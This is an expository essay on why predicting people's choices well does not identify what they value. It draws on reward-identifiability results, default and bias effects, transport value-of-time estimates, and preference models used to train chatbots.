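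Bobu and colleagues then tested whether the more accurate model also gave better inferences. They simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and used both models to infer the reward from every set. Inference was significantly better when the learner used the model that had generated the data. This supports premise 3 when one candidate is exactly right, which is also when the decomposition predicts no conflict. The simulations don't cover cases where neither model is exactly right, as was true for the human participants.

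Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, provide the best example of agreement with human data. They taught people a delivery game with known payoffs, such as 50 points for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep, and then collected 1,812 preferences between short stretches of driving from 50 people. They compared the usual model, in which people judge each stretch by its total reward, with one in which people judge it by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible driving.

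The regret model predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. When Knox and colleagues trained on small samples of the preferences, the rewards inferred with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than those inferred with the usual model. With larger samples, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model's results were usually slightly better.

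The two models in this study differ in how they connect preferences to reward. A car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape has a lower total reward than one speeding towards a wall, but most people would prefer the scrape. The regret model captures this preference and the usual model doesn't, so the regret model's advantage in prediction comes from the part of behaviour that carries information about reward. This is like predicting direction better in the earlier example, whereas much of the mixture model's improvement may have been like predicting speed better.

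*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (Xie, 2026), a simulation study, shows how hard it is to know in advance which kind of improvement a flexible model offers. Xie simulated participants who repeatedly chose among four options with drifting payoffs, then fitted several predictors to their choices. One was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, the language model that Centaur is built on. When the participants' choices depended on payoffs and not on habit, Llama had a negative log-likelihood of 0.392, against 0.556 for a simple reinforcement-learning model. Even when trained without payoff information, Llama scored 0.475, far better than the 1.386 expected from guessing, because past choices are highly informative about the next one.

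Xie next replaced each participant's payoff history with another participant's and measured how closely the change in each model's predictions matched the change in the true process. Llama's error was 0.539 and the simple model's was 0.407, so the better predictor was less accurate about how choices depended on payoffs. In a second task, with choices on a grid of 25 squares, Llama was better on both measures. The payoffs were points that participants received, so these tests didn't measure how well the models infer what someone values, and Xie fine-tuned Llama only once for each condition. Still, the results suggest that better prediction of choices doesn't reliably mean a more accurate account of how they depend on payoffs.

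### Choice data without a recorded reward

Someone who defends the argument from predictive accuracy could accept all of this and recommend more flexible models and more data. Grossman and Domingos note that with unlimited data, an unrestricted model fitted by maximum likelihood is also optimal for classification. By the same reasoning, a flexible enough predictor would learn both the speed pattern and the direction pattern given enough data, and the two scores would no longer conflict.

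That defence works only if the data include the rewards, and ordinary choice data don't. The experiments behind Centaur and its successors recorded what people saw, what they chose and often what they were paid, but not what each person valued. A held-out score on such data tests only $m(x)$, the middle term of the decomposition. It can't test $m(x \mid r)$, which it measures according to premise 2, or $m(r \mid x)$, which is needed to learn values.

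In the speed example, suppose a dataset contains one choice from each of many people, half with each reward, and no record of who has which. 90% of the choices are fast and half go left. Model A predicts exactly that, so no model can predict the choices better, even though Model A is useless for inferring rewards. Model B scores −1.386, the same as treating all four combinations of speed and direction as equally likely.

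Researchers can get around this by assigning people a reward, as the grid and delivery experiments did, but they can't easily be sure that people adopt it. Bobu and colleagues point out that participants told to take a short route around an obstacle may also care about how close they pass to it. In a later experiment, where 12 people guided a real robot arm, the researchers had no true reward to compare with, so they measured only how consistent the inferred rewards were. Their model was more consistent than the Boltzmann model for single demonstrations in two of three tasks, but less consistent when they pooled everyone's demonstrations. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a learner can be consistently wrong.

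Assigning preferences to a language model raises the same difficulty. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 personas with different priorities, such as concern for the environment, and inferred preferences from how the models then played cooperation games. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions but differed in places. Where they differed, the inference could have been wrong or the model might never have adopted the priority it was given, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

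With many recorded choices from each person, a model could learn that some people usually go left and others usually go right, and it would predict better than Model A. But we still could not tell from the choices which group has which reward, because a model with the two rewards swapped would predict every choice equally well.

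## Different rewards behind the same predictions

The cafeteria diner takes the salad at 73% of lunches. Under a Boltzmann model without bias, this means the salad's reward is about 1 higher than the pasta's. That calculation ignored that the salad is already on the tray. Some people keep whatever is there out of habit or because they don't notice they could ask for something else.

Let $d$ be the reward of salad minus the reward of pasta, and let $b$ be the pull of the default. With $\beta$ still at 1, the two-option formula becomes:

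$$P(\text{salad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+b)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the sum $d + b$. The observed share fixes that sum at about 1, so every way of splitting it between reward and default fits equally well.

| Reward difference $d$ | Default effect $b$ | Predicted salad share | Preferred dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 73% | Salad, strongly |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | Salad |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | Neither |
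| −1 | 2 | 73% | Pasta |

The top row describes someone who dislikes having lunch chosen for them and usually keeps the salad anyway.

More lunches don't help, because they only fix the sum more precisely. Suppose a learner starts with independent bell-curve priors for $d$ and $b$, both centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unlimited lunches show that $d + b = 1$. The learner's best estimate of $d$ is then 0.5, with a 24% probability that the diner prefers pasta. Changing only the prior for $b$, by making it a third as wide, would raise the estimate to 0.9 and lower the probability to 0.2%.

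Premise 1 assumes there is a right observation model, and perhaps one row of the table does describe this diner. But all four rows get the same held-out score, so we can't tell from the score which one does. If we judge closeness by the score, premise 3 fails too, because a learner can predict the diner's lunches as well as anyone could and still recommend the wrong dish.

### Default effects in retirement saving

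Economists face the same difficulty with 401(k) plans, which are American workplace savings accounts. Employees tend to stay at whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2022) asked what default a policymaker should set without knowing whether this behavior reflects a preference that matters for people's welfare or a mistake. They found that the best policy depends on the answer. If employees stay because opting out is a real burden, the default should be one that few will want to leave. If they stay mostly by mistake, the policymaker should push them to choose for themselves.

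In an earlier draft, Goldin and Reck used data on 401(k) contributions to estimate when the best policy changes. Pushing people to choose was best only if less than 6 to 9% of the apparent cost of opting out, or about $120 to $180, was a real cost to the employee. Those figures imply an apparent cost of around $2,000, which seems far too much for some paperwork, so much of it probably reflects employees' mistakes. Yet even if only 10% of it were real, minimising opt-outs would still be the best policy.

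### Any reward fits any behaviour

The cafeteria is a mild case. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $p$ is the planner and $R$ is the reward. The person's behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a rule for what they do in every situation, and a pair is compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the learner already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so it has nothing left to predict and only has to work out which pair produced the policy.

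Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. The one-line proof uses the planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

They combine this with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about acting on the wrong reward. For any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is at least half of the largest regret possible. If every reward remains a candidate, a failure of that size remains possible.

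On its own, this isn't very alarming. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. The paper's more surprising argument is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy but tell us nothing useful about the person:

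- The planner ignores the reward and produces $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. This person wants only to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

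These degenerate pairs are all close to the simplest possible. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a few more lines of code to apply the planner to the reward and output the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a few lines of code. If the shortest program for the policy were a million bits long, and converting a pair to the policy or the policy to a degenerate pair took a hundred more, every compatible pair would need at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate pairs would need at most 1,000,100.

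### The reversed pair

The same method produces a pair with exactly the opposite reward. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

If $(p, R)$ describes a diner who likes salad and is fairly good at getting what they like, $(-p, -R)$ describes one who dislikes salad and is equally good at getting what they dislike. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so favoring simpler programs barely helps distinguish the true reward from its opposite.

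Opposite rewards can also fit the same choice without such a perverse planner. In an example from the paper's appendix, a poker player with a very strong hand must call or fold. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but her opponent has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confident betting, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation, and in both cases she acts sensibly given her beliefs.

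### What the proofs establish

The steps of the argument have different standing.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy, given some planner | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs fit the policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| The reversed pair is about as simple as the original | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
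| The true pair is clearly more complex than the simplest | Conjectured, with informal arguments |

The middle two results depend on the programming language because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as a single 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. They call a language reasonable if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most a constant $c$ to its length, and they leave the question of how small $c$ should be to intuition. Ordinary languages probably qualify, since finding the best action takes a short loop and reversing a reward takes a minus sign.

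A small difference in length can still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a candidate's probability for every extra bit. If the true pair were ten bits shorter than its reverse, the prior would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. But a different reasonable language, in which "pick the worst option" was a basic command, might favour the reverse, and we can't learn which language to use by watching people.

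Counting running time as well as length penalizes the pair that rewards the person's own actions, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action. But it doesn't penalize the pair with zero reward, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially simple.

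The conjecture in the bottom row is the weakest step. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judgements about bias contain a great deal of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to give its size for each person and product, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has found a simple way to infer a sensible account of goals and biases from behaviour, despite centuries of trying.

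These points show that the true pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest description of the person's behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and its shortest description might include people's real goals and biases. The true pair would then be among the simplest. But the degenerate and reversed pairs would be nearly as simple, so simplicity would separate them from the true pair by only those few language-dependent bits.

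### A complete record of behaviour

Paul Christiano (2015), an AI safety researcher, had already made a less formal version of this argument. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical difficulty, and argued that it was still far from solved.

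For the diner, such a table would include lunches where pasta is the default. It might show that the diner usually keeps whatever is on the tray, but we still couldn't tell whether this reflects a bias or a sincere wish not to make a fuss.

Christiano's main point is that a perfect predictor only lets a machine imitate people. To do better than they do, the machine needs a model of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and he calls this model of errors "the main affair" for that purpose. A higher predictive score can't supply the model, because predicting mistakes raises the score just as predicting good decisions does.

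Christiano allowed an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. The Google Maps route function is one such success. He doubted that the method would extend to designing a city or running a company. He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour. Models like Centaur have since made some progress towards that but have not resolved his question. He thought cognitive science might eventually show that the question has no well-defined answer, which would directly undermine premise 1.

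### Ambiguity when the planner is known

Some ambiguity about rewards remains even if the learner knows the planner exactly, but it is much less serious because it doesn't affect which dish is preferred. The Boltzmann model predicts the same choices if we add 5 to the reward of both dishes, or if we double every reward and halve $\beta$.

Sequences of choices allow a further change called potential shaping. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The new reward for taking action $a$ is:

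$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $E$ is the average over the states that might follow. Suppose a walker passes through a park on the way to a café, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi = 5$ for the park and $\Phi = 0$ everywhere else. Entering the park now earns an extra 4.5. Leaving it on the next step costs 5, which counts for 4.5 because it comes one step later. The two cancel out, so the walker takes the same routes as before. A learner could therefore conclude that this person loves entering parks and hates leaving them, and no record of their walks would count against it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the general result, which holds however much data the learner has about a single policy.

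Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that for a Boltzmann planner this is almost the only ambiguity. The other possible change moves reward between the outcomes an action might have while keeping its average the same. Both changes are harmless if the inferred reward is used only to find the best policy in the environment where the data was gathered. They can do harm in an environment where the same actions lead to different outcomes, because the inferred reward may be almost unconstrained there, and this is a problem for premise 4.

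*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that a perfect fit is easy to construct. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, and later consequences are given no value, a Boltzmann planner reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. The paper also proves that this reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. But the proof assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model. If they have some other bias, the procedure still produces a reward, which may not be theirs.

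When the planner is known, the competing rewards agree about which policy is best in the original environment, but when it is unknown, one of them may rank the best policy last. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, if the learner has the right planner. But Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can remain however many environments the learner observes, because their planners already account for what the person would do in all of them.

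### Beliefs and discount factors

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually assume most of the model of how a person plans, but this leaves open the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the results of their actions. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour doesn't determine these and the reward together without further assumptions.

Suppose someone goes to the gym on half of all days. Going has an unpleasantness of $c$ today and may bring a health benefit worth 10 tomorrow, while staying at home is worth 0. Under the Boltzmann model, even odds mean that the two options have equal value, so $c = 10\gamma q$, where $\gamma$ is the person's discount factor and $q$ is the probability they assign to the benefit. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and complete confidence in the benefit infers that $c$ is 9. If the person is completely confident but has a discount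 factor of 0.5, the true $c$ is 5. If their discount factor is 0.9 but they think the benefit has only an even chance, the true $c$ is 4.5. All three accounts predict the same attendance, so the learner could predict this person's attendance correctly while believing that exercise is about twice as unpleasant for them as it is.

Larger problems leave more room for such errors. With ten situations and two actions in each, behaviour gives ten probabilities. The unknowns are twenty rewards, a discount factor, and beliefs about where each action leads from each situation, which take another 180 numbers. Researchers commonly remove most of these unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. A study of professional tennis that Rust coauthored instead took the reward as known, 1 for winning a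 game and 0 for losing, and used the servers' choices to infer their beliefs. It concluded that distorted beliefs explained why the servers played suboptimally.

Economists also often assume that they know the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, in every situation. Together with known beliefs and a known discount factor, this determines all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits behaviour perfectly, and predictions about a changed environment may fail. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for nearly all models of behaviour, a mistaken discount factor or a mistaken account of where actions lead can also produce a reward whose best policies aren't the best ones for the person.

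### Assumptions that break the tie

The degenerate pairs seem unnatural, because hardly anyone would believe that a diner wants nothing at all or hates every meal they choose. A modest rule, that people's behaviour serves their own reward better than chance overall, would exclude the pair with zero reward, the pair that always picks the worst option, and the reverse of any sensible pair. A second rule, that a reward can't simply be a list of everything the person does, would exclude the remaining degenerate pair. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that subtler versions would survive, such as a pair that explains half of a person's life as rote behaviour and the other half as a wish to do exactly what they do.

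The objection works against the most extreme conclusions, such as the idea that people want the opposite of everything they pursue. It is much weaker in the diner's case. Someone who generally serves their own interests well might eat the salad because they like it, or might not much want it and eat it because it was on the tray, and both possibilities are perfectly natural.

Armstrong and Mindermann call rules like these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that we can't learn from behaviour alone. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, those observers must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A learner could in principle use the same assumptions, but they vary between people. One study Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans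 and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Researchers can't use predictive accuracy to choose between competing normative assumptions either. According to the Alignment Forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance*, we attribute preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better. Normative assumptions can still solve the problem, but researchers have to defend them on grounds other than predictive accuracy.

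In practice, most researchers instead limit which planners they consider. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues that methods using only behaviour must rely on strong assumptions of this kind, and proposes learning how rewards lead to behaviour from cases where the reward is known. This replaces a guess about the planner with evidence, but it assumes the people in those cases plan the same way as everyone else.

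An inexact restriction can still be useful. If the cafeteria's manager is confident that the default effect lies between 0 and 0.5, then the reward difference lies between 0.5 and 1, and the diner prefers salad. If the effect could be as large as 2, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the manager can't tell which dish the diner prefers.

However, restricting the planner makes it harder to improve predictions, because researchers usually improve a predictor by letting the planner take more forms. Each added form may let more rewards fit the same choices. The original Boltzmann model yielded a single answer about what the diner wants only because it had no term for the default. Adding that term makes the model more realistic and would improve predictions across cafeterias with different defaults. But in a cafeteria where the salad is always on the tray, the new model predicts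 exactly as well as the original and no longer yields a single answer.

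## What a black-box predictor does and does not contain

The cafeteria model had separate terms for the reward of the salad and the pull of the default, even though we couldn't distinguish them from a record of lunches. A black-box predictor has neither term. It turns a description of a situation into a probability for each choice, and a value learner that adopts it still needs a way to infer a reward from it.

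### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that monitors what its owner eats and restocks it. The pantry never runs out of milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos once they are in the house, so they used to buy only a few small bags. The pantry starts ordering large bags, and then more of them. It accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating many more Doritos than they want to.

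Kleinberg et al. define an inversion problem as a task whose goal depends on a mental state that has to be inferred from behaviour because the data don't measure it directly. In a pure prediction problem, such as a shop forecasting its Doritos sales, only the behaviour matters. The pantry's maker has an inversion problem because it promised to learn what the owner prefers. More data would improve both the shop's and the pantry's forecasts, but wouldn't show how eating relates to wanting. Kleinberg et al. compare this to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return gives a distance only if you know how fast sound travels in water.

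Kleinberg et al.'s best real example is an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that orders posts gave lower ranks to posts by friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even after the researchers controlled for how much users cared about the content. In a survey, the same users valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show this pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts. Kleinberg et al. conclude that the first algorithm learned from quick, automatic clicks that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Survey answers are also an imperfect record of reward, since people may not want to admit to preferring their own group. But in a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which supports their explanation.

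A better predictor sometimes contains what we want. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and an algorithm trained to predict their diagnoses will reproduce those errors. If its engineers added hours worked as an input, the algorithm would predict tired radiologists' diagnoses more accurately. The engineers could also use it to predict what a radiologist would say at the start of a shift, which is probably closer to the radiologist's expert judgement. They would know to use this prediction because they already know that fatigue causes mistakes.

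We can always extract some reward from a predictor, for example by assuming a Boltzmann planner and treating the logarithm of each predicted probability as a reward. For the pantry's owner, this would give Doritos a very high reward. The method assumes that people have no biases, so we can't use it to find any.

A more hopeful idea is that a network can predict people well only by learning how they decide, including what they want. Researchers could then look inside the network for the reward, or experiment on it instead of on people. The idea depends on whether good predictions are evidence that the network has learned the mechanism people use.

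### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this for vision, using a dataset of people's choices of the odd one out among three photographs. An image-processing network represents each photograph as a list of numbers, and it can predict these choices by picking the photograph left over after pairing the two with the most similar lists. Researchers often improve the predictions by fitting a matrix that reweights and mixes the numbers. Avitan and Golan did this for 20 networks, using 4.5 million human judgements. Several networks then predicted people's choices almost as well as the disagreement between people allows, and no single one was significantly better than the rest.

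They then tested whether the best predictor would be the right model in a case where they knew the answer. They used each fitted network to generate artificial judgements, with as much randomness as human ones, and fitted all 20 networks to those judgements from scratch. If predictive accuracy identifies the mechanism, the network that generated the data should predict it best. This happened in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand judgements, and still in fewer than 80% with 4.2 million. The mistakes also had a pattern, with one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often coming first on data that another network had generated.

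Restricting the matrix made it easier to identify the right network but made predictions of human judgements worse. A researcher who cared only about prediction would therefore leave the matrix unrestricted, where the best-predicting network provides the least evidence about the mechanism.

This experiment concerned perception, not values, and picking the right network nearly four times out of five is far better than the one in twenty expected by chance. But the true model was always among the candidates, which won't be the case with real people.

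Xie's simulations of repeated choices are closer to the problem of inferring what people care about. When choices depended only on payoffs, swapping payoff histories between participants raised the negative log-likelihood by 2.07 for the true process but by only 0.19 for the fine-tuned Llama model. A researcher who experimented on Llama instead of the participants would conclude that the participants hardly cared about payoffs.

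### Learning the noise in a dataset

A predictor can also learn the peculiarities of an experiment. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas et al. (2024) compared the large gambling dataset that Peterson and colleagues had collected online with smaller datasets from laboratory experiments on students at two Israeli universities. Networks trained on the online data predicted the laboratory choices poorly, and a network trained on laboratory data did poorly on the online choices.

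To find out why, Thomas et al. looked for the problems on which the two kinds of network disagreed most. In most of these, one option was clearly better. The clearest case is stochastic dominance, where one gamble is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. In the laboratory data, people chose the dominant gamble 84% to 100% of the time on 95% of such problems. In the online data, the range was 62% to 97%.

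Thomas et al. suspected that the online participants were choosing more randomly than the laboratory participants. They took the network trained on laboratory data and added two adjustable numbers: the share of participants who guess, and a factor that shrinks the log odds of everyone else's choices towards zero. The best fit had 27.6% of people guessing and a factor of 0.62.

Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a certain gamble. The log odds are $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, which the factor reduces to 1.84, or a probability of 86%. Averaging this with the guessers, who choose the gamble half the time, gives:

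$$0.724 \times 0.86 + 0.276 \times 0.5 \approx 0.76$$

This adjustment reduced the laboratory network's squared error (multiplied by 100) on the online data from 2.69 to 1.49, closing more than half the gap to networks trained on the online data. Much of what only the online networks had learned can therefore be described as noise. A learner that treated log odds as differences in reward would infer a difference of 2.9 from the laboratory prediction above and 1.2 from the online one, even though the payoffs are the same.

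The result doesn't prove that a quarter of the online participants guessed. The datasets record only the share of people choosing each gamble, so some people guessing on every problem could produce the same shares as everyone guessing on some. Nearly half the gap is still unexplained, and the experiments also differed in country, pay and number of repetitions. Thomas et al. note that laboratory participants often ignore instructions too.

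Thomas et al. also tried a standard tool for explaining neural networks, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. It didn't straightforwardly lead them to stochastic dominance, an explanation they found by using concepts economists and psychologists had already developed.

### What an hour of travel time is worth

Transport researchers use choice models specifically to measure rewards. Governments deciding whether to build a faster railway want to know the value of time, which is how much travellers would pay to save an hour. In a Boltzmann model (which transport researchers call a logit model), this is the coefficient on time divided by the coefficient on cost. If each minute lowers the reward of a trip by 0.10 and each dollar lowers it by 0.25, a minute is worth $0.40 and an hour $24. Doubling every reward doesn't change this ratio, so the value of time avoids one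 of the ambiguities that remain even when the planner is known.

A neural network has no such coefficients. Researchers instead measure how its predicted probability $P$ of choosing a trip responds to small changes in the trip's time and cost:

$$\text{value of time} = \frac{\partial P / \partial\,\text{time}}{\partial P / \partial\,\text{cost}}$$

People usually dislike slow and expensive trips, so both slopes should be negative, which makes their ratio, the value of time, positive. If one of the network's slopes has the wrong sign, the value of time is negative. If the cost slope is close to zero, the value of time can be enormous.

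Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, studied 8,418 answers from a survey in Singapore, where people chose between walking, public transport, ride sharing, driving and an autonomous vehicle. They trained the same network 100 times on the same data, varying only the randomness in training. On average, the networks predicted choices 5 to 8 percentage points more accurately than the logit model. Three of them had similar accuracies (60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6%) but predicted very different responses to the cost of driving. In the first, the predicted probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from \$7 to \$9. In the third, the probability increased as the cost rose above \$25, where there was little data.

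The values of time from the 100 networks varied widely, and some were negative, but the averages were more sensible. In one network, the median traveller's value of time was about \$27 an hour, close to the average American wage and within the range of earlier studies. The networks' estimate of the total benefit of making driving a dollar cheaper was about \$520, close to the logit model's \$491. A planner who needs only a typical figure might therefore get a reasonable one from a network, but the estimates for individuals are much less reliable.

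Later studies have found similar problems. In *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025), most models gave median values of time of the same order as the logit model's, but several gave extreme values for some travellers. A general-purpose network in *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025) gave negative median values of time for both cars and public transport, compared with $12.64 an hour from a logit model. Versions with more structure gave reasonable medians. Two networks in *DeepLogit* (2025) predicted that, on trips under 40 minutes, making a route slower would attract more passengers.

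Newer and more accurate predictors haven't solved this. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Mitra, a network pretrained on many tables of data so that it needs little adjustment for a new one. On Swiss data, Mitra predicted 77.7% of choices correctly, against 63.7% for logit. But its median value of time was 0.30 Swiss francs an hour, compared with 79.7 for the logit model and about 71 in a published estimate for the same data. On London data, raising the cost of a trip failed to lower the predicted probability of choosing it in nearly half of cases, and 65% of the values of time for driving were negative.

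Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that Mitra confuses who chooses a trip with why they choose it. If rich people take more expensive trips, a high price is a sign of a rich traveller, and a network may learn to associate high prices with certain choices. This helps it predict choices at existing prices, but if a planner raised fares based on its predictions, travellers could respond very differently from what it predicted.

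However, a plausible value of time isn't necessarily correct. Nobody observes the true value, and the logit model gives plausible signs partly because researchers can force its coefficients to be negative. For public transport in London, the logit model valued an hour at £1.76, below the researchers' own benchmark of £5 to £20 for commuters. Mitra's median of £7.47 was within that range, even though 40% of its individual estimates were negative.

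Villarraga and Daziano's *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) attributes much of the instability to small datasets. With only a few thousand choices, many settings of a large network predict about equally well but imply contradictory things about what people value. More data should reduce this disagreement, but not the ambiguity between the diner's taste and habit. More data also wouldn't necessarily stop a network from mistaking wealth for a liking for high prices, because the larger dataset could contain the same confound.

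### Preferences without a single reward

Travel researchers at least assume that there is a reward to find. Some new preference models for chatbots drop this assumption. Bradley-Terry gives each response one number, so it can't represent a cycle in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three reward differences must add up to zero:

$$(r(A)-r(B)) + (r(B)-r(C)) + (r(C)-r(A)) = 0$$

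Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. The reward differences A − B, B − C, and C − A sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. If the preferred response in each pair wins 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an alternative, the general preference model, which gives each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version, these place the response at an angle $\theta$ on a circle, and $\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ replaces the difference in reward between responses $i$ and $j$. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 70%. The average negative log-likelihood falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

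*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no single numerical reward can represent cycles like this. Developers can still train a chatbot by treating the preference probabilities as a game in which two players each try to produce the response people prefer. The aim is to find a strategy that no other strategy beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, that strategy is to give A, B and C equally often, as in rock-paper-scissors. It determines how the chatbot responds, but doesn't identify which response people value most.

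Huang and colleagues prefer a hybrid that adds an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic score. One reason is that when responses are compared only by their positions on a single circle, none can beat every member of a cycle, but people might well agree that one answer is better than all three answers in a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test of preference models, the hybrid outperformed both Bradley-Terry and the general preference model, for example by 1.23% when built on a small language model from Google.

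The ordinary part of the hybrid is hard to interpret as the person's reward, because it depends on which responses are included. The theorem behind the hybrid separates the two parts by requiring the cyclic part to average to zero over all possible responses, so a response's reward is in effect its average score against the others. If A, B and C are the only responses, they all get the same reward. If we add two near-copies of B, A gets the highest reward, because it beats B. If we add two near-copies of C instead, B gets the highest. The rewards change even though nobody's preference between any two responses has changed.

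A cycle in the data also doesn't mean that any one person has cyclic preferences. Suppose three annotators rank the responses as follows:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each annotator's choices fit an ordinary reward. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With slightly smaller scores, the circle model predicts these pooled choices perfectly, although it describes none of the three annotators. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in language models' choices may similarly come from a mixture of consistent orderings.

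Pairwise data often can't show which explanation is right. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two responses can't identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models whether people who like one response also tend to like another. It proves that, in this model, infinitely many such patterns fit the same pairwise data, but asking people to choose the best of three responses identifies the right one.

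### Giving the network a smaller job

A black-box predictor can still show how much a simple model is missing. A simple model's errors could come from unavoidable randomness or from a pattern it can't represent. Peterson and colleagues' most flexible network predicted choices between gambles better than their more constrained ones did, so at least some of the simpler networks' errors weren't random. The network in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* likewise predicted choices in strategic games better than theories of those games did. Such a gap shows there is a pattern to find, but the pattern could be part of the reward, a bias, or, as Thomas et al. found, the noise in one dataset.

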